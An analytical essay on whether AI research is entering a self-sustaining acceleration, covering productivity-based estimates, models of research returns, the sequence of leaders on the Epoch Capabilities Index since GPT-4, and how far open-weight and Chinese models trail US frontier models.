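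Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity and that Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about seven points higher, quadrupled it. If both estimates were accurate, productivity rose 10% per point, which is similar to the previous figure. But this is a gain in labour alone, so with an exponent of 0.55, research output would rise by less than 6% per point. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

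The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If progress is tenfold and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year with no extra algorithmic progress, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

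In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, and little reason to expect it to stay there.

Naam is much more sceptical and argued in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the central figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.7. If 15% is the right threshold, Naam's factor would put the current gain between 1.5% and 3% per point. The seven points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would then have raised research effort by 11% to 23%. That is far less than Anthropic's staff reported, but it would be possible if most of their extra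 output had little value or had to wait for experiments.

### A burst that ends

The loop could also cross the threshold for a time and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of model development than others, and give a simple case in which two processes each use half of a company's computing power. AI makes one of them ever more efficient but can't improve the other. Progress is rapid at first, but even if the first process came to need no computing power, the total needed would fall only by half. The acceleration would therefore end after at most one doubling of overall efficiency.

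Some methods can also bring only limited gains. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI may be most useful for this kind of work, because a program can quickly check whether the new version is faster. It is much harder to check whether a new model design will still be better after a full-sized training run. If the pace of progress doubled mainly because of tuning existing software, it would therefore be a poor guide to the pace in the following years.

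AI progress could keep accelerating even if the software loop alone would die out, because revenue can also drive it. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower, but it is clearly running within individual companies.

### Two ways to run short

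Tadepalli's model of AI research separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. The other calculations combine the two. Most earlier models treat many weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by that logic, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

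When AI's cost and the range of tasks it can do are measured separately, the feedback loop can weaken in two ways. If AI becomes very cheap but can't learn new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. With half the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, research output would be at most about six times what humans could produce alone, using the paper's central value for how easily one task can substitute for another. If AI learns every task but gets no cheaper, the company has to spread the same small AI workforce over more tasks. An AI workforce the size of the human staff could at most double output, however many tasks it could do.

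An explosion therefore needs both returns to exceed 1:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $r_E$ is the return for efficiency and $r_C$ the return for capability. The inputs are as follows, with growth rates converted into yearly factors in brackets:

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| $g_\nu$ | Growth in efficiency | 0.92 (2.5-fold) |
| $g_R$ | Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4-fold) |
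| $g_h$ | Growth in METR's 50% time horizon | 1.93 (6.9-fold) |
| $s$ | Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 |
| $k$ | How fast human-only work shrinks as horizons grow | 1.31 |
| $\sigma$ | How well one research task can make up for another | 0.61 |

Tadepalli takes the new step of using time horizons to estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks. The method assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the spread of task lengths determines how much work a longer horizon automates. Using 96 tasks that METR timed with skilled people, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

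The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, but a fall of about 6% in the efficiency return would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it reflects only the spread of the published evidence and depends on the model being correct.

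METR's tasks are a questionable stand-in for AI research. METR chose them to test models, and very long tasks are expensive to time, so the suite may include fewer long tasks than real laboratory work does. The paper uses a wide range for $k$ to allow for this. At the bottom of that range, with the other inputs unchanged, the capability return would still be about 1.4. The assumption that models can do all tasks up to a certain length is harder to defend, because models failed many short tasks and completed some long ones in METR's tests.

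Efficiency is the greater source of uncertainty. Its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The available measurements of algorithmic progress disagree by more than a factor of ten. Prices of open models suggest that the computing power needed for a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. A study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. But another team retrained old designs with and without individual improvements, and attributed most of the gain to changes that help more at larger scales. Only about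 2.6-fold of the roughly 6,900-fold gain over eleven years was independent of scale.

If that last result applies to an explosion on fixed hardware, the efficiency return is about 0.1 and the loop would die out quickly. The result is not decisive, because it concerns training, while Tadepalli's model depends on how much compute it takes to run a finished AI system. The estimated return also depends on the assumed inputs. If research effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, efficiency growth of 0.92 would give a return of 0.84, below the threshold.

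The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49% is therefore best read as a result for AI labour alone. Adding a limit on experiments to the model would make an explosion harder to sustain.

The two papers are more compatible than their results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement adds to research effort today, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition describes where the trends lead once AI does nearly all the tasks. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but strong enough later, as long as efficiency keeps improving and experiments don't become the bottleneck.

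### The path in AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027 reaches a fast take-off in a way that these calculations largely leave out. Its forecast gives a prominent role to AI with superhuman research taste, the ability to choose which ideas are worth testing. In Tadepalli's model, AI that chooses better than any person counts only as more efficient at that one task. But better choices could also relieve the shortage of experiments. If only one idea in ten works and AI could pick it out, a company would need a tenth as many experiments to make the same number of discoveries.

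So far, progress has been somewhat slower than in the scenario. In April 2026, the 80% time horizon of Mythos Preview was below the four hours projected in the scenario for the end of 2025. A delay of a few months is weak evidence against the scenario as a whole, because its fastest progress comes after AI has taken over most of the research. The delay also doesn't support the claim that the take-off has begun.

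### Experiments instead of trends

More years of the same data might not settle the question. Staff, chips and algorithms have all grown together, so the data contain hardly any periods in which one grew while the others stood still. An explosion on fixed hardware would be such a period. Researchers also estimate the return to research by dividing one steady growth rate by another, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this shortcut to hold once a feedback loop makes growth unsteady.

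Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can replace computing power by fitting two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution at all, in which case fixed hardware would stop the loop, to substitution so easy that the limit on hardware would hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They add that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments.

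Expert opinion can't replace the missing data. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may know more about the newest systems, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join such companies. The sample can't distinguish between these explanations, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

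The most direct test would be for a company to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. A company could also measure the link behind the 9% estimate by randomly assigning researchers to stronger or weaker models and comparing what they achieve.

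The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Suppose doubling both would double progress. If doubling either one alone would raise progress by about 40%, then each can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If doubling either one alone would add almost nothing, a large number of AI researchers would soon run out of useful work unless computing power also grew. The managers' answers would be guesses, but they would be estimates of how overall progress depends on researchers and computing power, which surveys of personal productivity don't measure.

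Companies could also publish figures they already have. The paper's list includes the training compute of models released since 2024, the number of researchers (not counting other staff), and spending on experiments and on AI agents for research. Tadepalli would prioritize better measurements of efficiency. Outsiders would find it harder to test whether improvements found on small models still work at full size, because the final test costs as much as training a leading model.

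## Who leads, and for how long: the top of the index since GPT-4

Outsiders can't run experiments inside AI companies, but they can see which one has the best released model. If a feedback loop ran mainly inside one company, that company should stay at the top of the ECI, and its rivals should take longer and longer to match each new model it releases. Individual models have instead spent less time at the top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for four months.

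Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 at the top of the index in February 2024. Including that change, the top model changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*. The article's two explanations are that GPT-4 was far ahead of its time and that competition has since become much fiercer. Both may be true, but short stays are poor evidence for either, because a company can also end its own model's stay by releasing a better one.

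### What ends a model's stay

The length of a stay at the top depends on how fast the top score rises and how much each new record adds. In Epoch AI's September table, the eleven records after OpenAI's o1 raised the top score by 19.8 points, an average of 1.8 points each. At a rate of 14 points a year, a 1.8-point gain takes just under seven weeks, which is the observed median stay. If developers released models twice as often, with half the improvement each time, the typical stay would halve even if the gaps between companies did not change.

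OpenAI has often released small upgrades. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and AI Central's *A week of new models* reports that it was the company's first newly trained base model since GPT-4.5. The versions in between added further training to the same base. A company two years ahead of everyone else could release a small upgrade every month, and each of its models would lead for only a month.

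A long stay at the top can also mean that the frontier has stalled, as it did between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had not clearly improved on GPT-4 in that time. Its November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0, compared with 126.2 for the original. In a take-off driven by one company, the leader would instead keep setting new records while its rivals fell behind.

### Changes between companies

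Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. This table groups the records by company and extends them to November 2026:

| Company | At the top | Length | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 50 weeks | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 6 weeks | Claude 3 Opus |
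| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 10 weeks | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 12 weeks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 29 weeks | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 2 weeks | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 31 weeks | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 3 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro |
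| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 26 weeks | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June to September 2026 | 12 weeks | Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | September to November 2026 | About 10 weeks | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | From November 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.2 |

OpenAI's position looks much stronger by time in the lead than by the count of models. Between GPT-4's loss of the lead and the release of Fable 5.2, OpenAI had the top model about three-quarters of the time and Anthropic about a fifth. Google led for less than six weeks in total, and xAI and Meta never led. But OpenAI's longest runs after GPT-4 lasted 29, 31 and 26 weeks, with no tendency to lengthen, and its latest run was much shorter.

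The June 2026 change of lead is uncertain because the scores were close. When Fable 5 took the lead, ProPakistani reported that it was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's table from early July, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 led again, 162.5 to 161.7. Neither company had released a new version of these models; the order changed because Epoch had refitted the index with more data. If the July order is right, OpenAI's lead lasted almost nine months instead of six.

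Google did better on another index in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index in September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead, and Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held or shared the top score within about two months.

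### From points to months

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra stood at 167 on the ECI and Anthropic's latest model at 165. At 14 points a year, a gap of two points is worth

$$\frac{2}{14}\times 12\approx 1.7\ \text{months}.$$

The scores are too imprecise to support even this small lead. In Epoch's September table, the 90% intervals for the best models extend about three points either way. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the interval for their difference extends about 4.4 points either way. OpenAI could then have been anywhere from two months behind to five and a half months ahead. Errors that affect both models alike would narrow this range. Still, Epoch has since raised Astra's score to 169, a revision as large as the September gap.

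Leads of similar size can also take very different times to close. In July 2023, GPT-4 was 6.7 points ahead of Claude 2, the best model from any other company in Epoch's table, and Anthropic took nearly eight more months to catch up. In December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of its closest rival, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google passed it within three and a half months, because by then OpenAI's rivals had also learned to train reasoning models.

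Where possible, we should therefore measure a lead by how long another company took to reach the same score. This requires only the order of the scores, so it avoids Lewis's objection that a point may not have a fixed size. Rivals took almost twelve months to match GPT-4, but only about three and a half months each to match o1 and GPT-5. Anthropic passed GPT-6 Astra in a little over two months. If one company were pulling away, these times should have grown longer.

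o3 is the exception, and it shows the weakness of this method. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after twelve weeks, but no rival clearly beat o3 until Gemini 3 Pro, after 31 weeks. In Epoch's July table, Grok 4 and o3 have the same score. Another company therefore took either three or seven months to match o3, depending on whether we count a difference far too small to measure.

### Google, xAI and Meta

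Epoch's September table is recent enough to compare the five leading US developers in mid-August 2026 with their positions a year earlier. It gives their best released models as follows:

| Developer | Gap to the top, August 2025 | Gap to the top, August 2026 | 2026 gap at 14 points a year | Time since the frontier first reached the developer's 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leading | 0.8 points | 3 weeks | Not applicable |
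| Anthropic | 5.6 points | Leading | None | Not applicable |
| Google | 4.2 points | 5.4 points | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| xAI | 3.1 points | 6.3 points | 5.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Meta | 17.0 points | 7.3 points | 6.3 months | 6.2 months |

Up to August, the gap between first and fifth place shrank from 17 points to about seven. Meta accounted for most of the change, gaining 22 points when it moved from Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark 1.2. Google and xAI slipped a little, but by no more than the uncertainty in the scores.

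Google's gap probably overstated how far behind it was. Its best score, 157.1, came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its smaller, cheaper models. The latest of its larger Pro models in the table is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February. On the current Artificial Analysis index, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 and Fable 5.2 scores 65, while GPT-6 Astra scores about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have ECI scores of 174 and 169. If the two indices move together over that range, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 171 on the ECI, which would put it between two and three months behind Fable 5.2. This estimate is very rough because the conversion rests on only two models.

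The two ways of counting months roughly agree in the table, but they diverge when the frontier jumps. xAI's Grok 4.6 is 18 points behind Fable 5.2, which comes to 15 months at 14 points a year. Yet the frontier had passed Grok 4.6's score only nine months before Fable 5.2 came out. Dividing by the old rate exaggerates the lag because the frontier covered the last part of the distance much faster. Looking up the date when the frontier passed a score has a different problem, which is that a tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. If Meta's score had been 0.1 points lower, its lag would have been eight months instead of six.

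Any such gap also depends on the day it is measured, because a developer falls steadily further behind in public between its releases, then catches up all at once. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic's best released model, Claude Opus 4.8, was four points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or more than three months at the usual rate. A day later, Fable 5 put the company in first place, although the progress behind it had taken much longer than a day.

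### Release dates are choices

OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it only on 16 April 2025. In the meantime, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and led the index for 16 days. If the December version of o3 would have scored above 144.6, 2.4 points below the released version's score, OpenAI already had the better model throughout those 16 days. Its run at the top would then have lasted more than 14 months, from September 2024 to November 2025, passing GPT-4's as the longest on record. Counting from release dates instead splits that run into two shorter leads, with Google's between them.

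Companies also seem to time their releases in response to one another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Nobody can train a leading model in eight days, so OpenAI must have had Astra nearly ready when Fable 5.2 took the lead. Astra scores 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, which narrowed Fable 5.2's lead over OpenAI from about eight points to three. Most of the gap on 9 November was therefore progress that OpenAI had made but not yet released.

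This bias may hide a runaway leader in particular. A company that is well ahead can delay releasing its best model, for safety tests or for commercial reasons, while a company that is behind gains customers by releasing its own immediately. The public scores would then show a close race even if the leader had a much better model internally.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how large the error can be. Anthropic gave it to roughly forty vetted partners in April 2026, and Epoch did not score it. In the public record at the time, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 trailed GPT-5.4 Pro by 3.6 points, or about three months. If Mythos Preview is included at its estimated score of 159 to 161, Anthropic was instead 0.5 to 2.5 points ahead and would have led the index for 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's unreleased models later in the year could have had a similar effect.

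Restrictions can also distort a publicly available model's score. Claude Mythos 5 had no public release, so outside evaluators tested Fable 5, its public version, which refuses some requests. Evaluators can count a refusal as a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. Suppose Fable 5 could have solved 70% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60% (invented figures). The fallback would lower the overall result by 0.8 percentage points, while counting the refusals as failures would lower it by 5.6, so the choice of scoring rule could easily decide which company is in first place.

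The same problem affects OpenAI's comparison of its new model with Fable 5.2. Mynavi News reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in several steps, at about 5% of the cost. OpenAI left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to another model. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 higher overall, so each company can cite a test that its own model wins.

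Some restricted systems don't appear on the index. OpenAI allows only approved security customers to use GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS. Epoch's July table lists Google's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score. A company could have a large lead in cybersecurity or mathematics that no comparison of general-purpose models would reveal.

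### A shared acceleration, or the start of a lead?

The sequence of leaders is not evidence against a feedback loop shared by several companies, because such a loop could speed them all up without changing their order. The rise in each company's best score is a better check. In the year to mid-August 2026, OpenAI gained 11.7 points, Google 11.3 and xAI 9.2, all below the usual 14, while Anthropic gained 18 and Meta 22. Public models therefore showed no sign of a general acceleration by then, although they could not reflect unreleased work.

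Anthropic is the only company whose recent results look like the early part of a growing lead. Its best model was about three points behind the best rival model in November 2025, almost one point ahead in June 2026 and five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in November 2026. This eight-point change in a year fits METR's finding that Anthropic sped up more than the industry as a whole, but it could also mean that Anthropic caught up and then released one unusually good model.

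The November gap is probably smaller than it looks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes those two models as the top two on the ECI, so GPT-6.2 Astra has already replaced GPT-6 Astra as the closest known competitor. Hong tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can therefore lead the index and still have serious weaknesses in ordinary work.

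If OpenAI's score rises 14 points a year from Astra's 169 in early September, it will reach 174 in mid-January 2027, about two months after Anthropic did. A match by then would put Anthropic's lead within the range of leads over the past two years. If no rival has matched Fable 5.2 by late October 2027, Anthropic's lead will have outlasted GPT-4's, and a loop confined to one company would become a much more serious explanation.

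## How far open-weight and Chinese models trail, and what could widen the gap

US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, so a feedback loop inside the leading US companies should leave Chinese models further and further behind. Several more ordinary causes would also widen the gap.

Much of the evidence compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The leading US companies keep the parameters of their best models private, while nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, as Epoch AI points out. These Chinese models include Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models. Open models' lag behind closed ones is therefore largely the same as Chinese models' lag behind US ones.

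### The measured lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match a closed model's ECI score (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3), and that the average gap was 7 points (0 to 14). The delay varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model on its release in July 2024 and stayed level for seven weeks.

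For January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (7 to 11). *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June described this as a slight widening, but both new averages lie within the earlier intervals. Epoch had also switched from averaging over score levels in 2025 to averaging over days in 2026, which gives more weight to long waits.

From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the top of the ECI came from the US. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

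The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and found it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

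| Comparison | Period or model | Lag | What counts as catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, ECI | 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | No significant difference in score |
| Open and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | No significant difference in score |
| Open and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 6 months | A higher score |
| China and US, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months | A score within 1 point |
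| China and US, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | Similar overall capability |
| China and US, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | Similar overall capability |
| China and US, CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4 months | Similar cyber capability |

CAISI fits a simpler version of the ECI's formula to individual tasks, using the same slope for all of them. On its scale, which resembles the Elo ratings in chess, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

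CAISI has a stake in the comparison. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the US Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science test to check that it was running the model correctly.

### Why eight points can mean four months

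At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points, yet Epoch measured a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It refits the index to many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

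On 28 May 2026, the last day in Epoch's data, the lag depended heavily on the rule used to measure it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open model at 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro led overall with 159.4. The first closed model to beat 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in mid-November, so the lag under the strict rule was 6.3 months. But Kimi K2.6 was only 2.6 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, and the uncertainty in both scores is larger than that. If Epoch's test treats those two models as level, the lag starts in early February, when GPT-5.3 Codex set the next record, and is 3.7 months. Because top scores rise 14 points a year, each point of tolerance shortens the lag by almost a month.

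The comparison by country has a tolerance of only one point, and it includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4. Its seven-month average is therefore not evidence that Chinese models trail further than open ones. The one-point rule is also sensitive to small revisions. In the table behind that comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, too far to count as level. After Epoch refitted the index in 2026, the difference was 0.8 points, which would count as level.

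The forum post *How far behind are open models?* takes one score threshold at a time, such as 30% on a given test, and compares the dates when the first closed and first open models crossed it, which avoids combining benchmarks. A commenter calculates that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails one group of models by five months and another by eight or nine. An open model that crosses several thresholds at once can look very late at the lowest one simply because nobody released an open model in the meantime.

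### A wider gap with the same lag

When progress speeds up across the board, gaps in points widen even if lags in months stay the same. A follower that stays four months behind the frontier trails by 4.7 points if the frontier rises 14 points a year, and by 9.3 points if it rises 28.

The table compares this follower with a rival that keeps to the old pace of 14 points a year after the frontier speeds up to 28:

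| Months since the frontier sped up | Gap to a follower with a constant lag | Gap to a rival at the old pace | That rival's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 9.3 points | 9.3 points | 4 months |
| 8 | 9.3 points | 14.0 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 9.3 points | 18.7 points | 8 months |

The two cases are identical for the first four months, so a sudden widening in points can't show whether followers are losing time.

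In June 2026, the lag in time was short but the gap in scores was large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60, so the frontier had moved 9 points in little more than three months.

### Public tests and private ones

Developers can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is by tuning it for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI says its own figures may understate the gap for this reason, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests. CAISI's evaluations support this. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as models eight months old, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied two months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on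 PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language.

These are success rates from CAISI's two reports, in per cent, with gaps where a report gives no result:

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 42 | 44 | 60 | 61 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Semi-private | | 46 | 63 | | 79 |
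| ExploitBench (cyber) | Public | 21 | | | 38 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive (cyber) | Public | 39 | 32 | 46 | 48 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 75 | 74 | 79 | 87 | 81 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 99 |

The Chinese models are far behind on the two tests with restricted access, but secrecy isn't the only difference between the tests. All five models score at least 90% on the science and mathematics questions, which leaves little room for a large gap. The Chinese models are also far behind on both cyber benchmarks, which are public. Like PortBench, the cyber benchmarks are difficult and require a model to work through many steps with tools.

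A fairer comparison is between PortBench and SWE-bench Verified, because both test programming and neither is close to 100%. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench, which is public, and five times on PortBench, which is private, as we would expect if GLM-5.2 had been tuned to the public test. But Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both. Opus 4.8 also gained eight percentage points over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench and almost nothing on PortBench, so if relatively better results on the public test are a sign of tuning, US developers tune their models too.

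Chinese developers probably do some tuning, but these results can't show how much of the difference between two months and eight is due to it. A developer can also get a flattering comparison without tuning, by reporting only the tests on which its model does well. Evaluators could measure tuning more directly by writing one set of tasks, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. If later models improved much more on the public half, the difference would be due to publication.

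Tuning cannot widen the real gap. It can make the measured gap widen suddenly when an index adds new or private tests.

### Narrowing or widening in late 2026?

Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about which way the gap is moving. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the best Chinese models 3% behind, a record low, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The figure comes from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked sixth with a score of 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Because LiveBench barely separates the leading models, a small gap on it is weak evidence that Chinese models are only a short time behind.

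Chinese models have slipped on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 ranked third in July and ninth by mid-September, after US companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports late-November scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The 18-point gap is twice the gap in June, but in the meantime Artificial Analysis had changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse. To convert the 18 points into months, we would need to know when a closed model first scored 47 on the new version.

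Tom's Hardware also reports that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the spring's strict estimate of six months. The article's nine-month figure is a projection of what the lag might become if US restrictions are effective. The measurements from 2026 range from four to eight months, depending on the test and on what counts as catching up, and they show no clear sign so far that the lag is growing.

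### Computing power and export controls

Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the main limit on Chinese AI is the supply of advanced chips and memory. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but can't turn it into AI progress without chips.

Epoch's table lists the training compute of Kimi K2.5 as $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations and that of GPT-5 as $6.6\times10^{25}$, about 11 times as much, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both sides' training compute grew fourfold a year (an invented rate), a company with an eleventh of the leader's compute would stay 21 months behind in compute. The measured lag in capability is much shorter, so Chinese developers must be making up for most of the compute shortage in other ways. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored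 xAI's Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4 came out, with about 1% of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

Chinese developers do well for the computing power they have. Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models 11 days apart in the summer of 2025, with nearly the same estimated training compute, and Alibaba's scored five points higher on the ECI. The scores' uncertainty intervals overlap, and tuning may have helped Alibaba's model, but the result fits the view that a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back more than a lack of skill does.

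A chip shortage lengthens the lag only if it gets worse, which may now be happening. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity, and that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases. Chinese-made chips are a poor substitute, since it would take 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match one Nvidia Rubin R200 on low-precision calculations.

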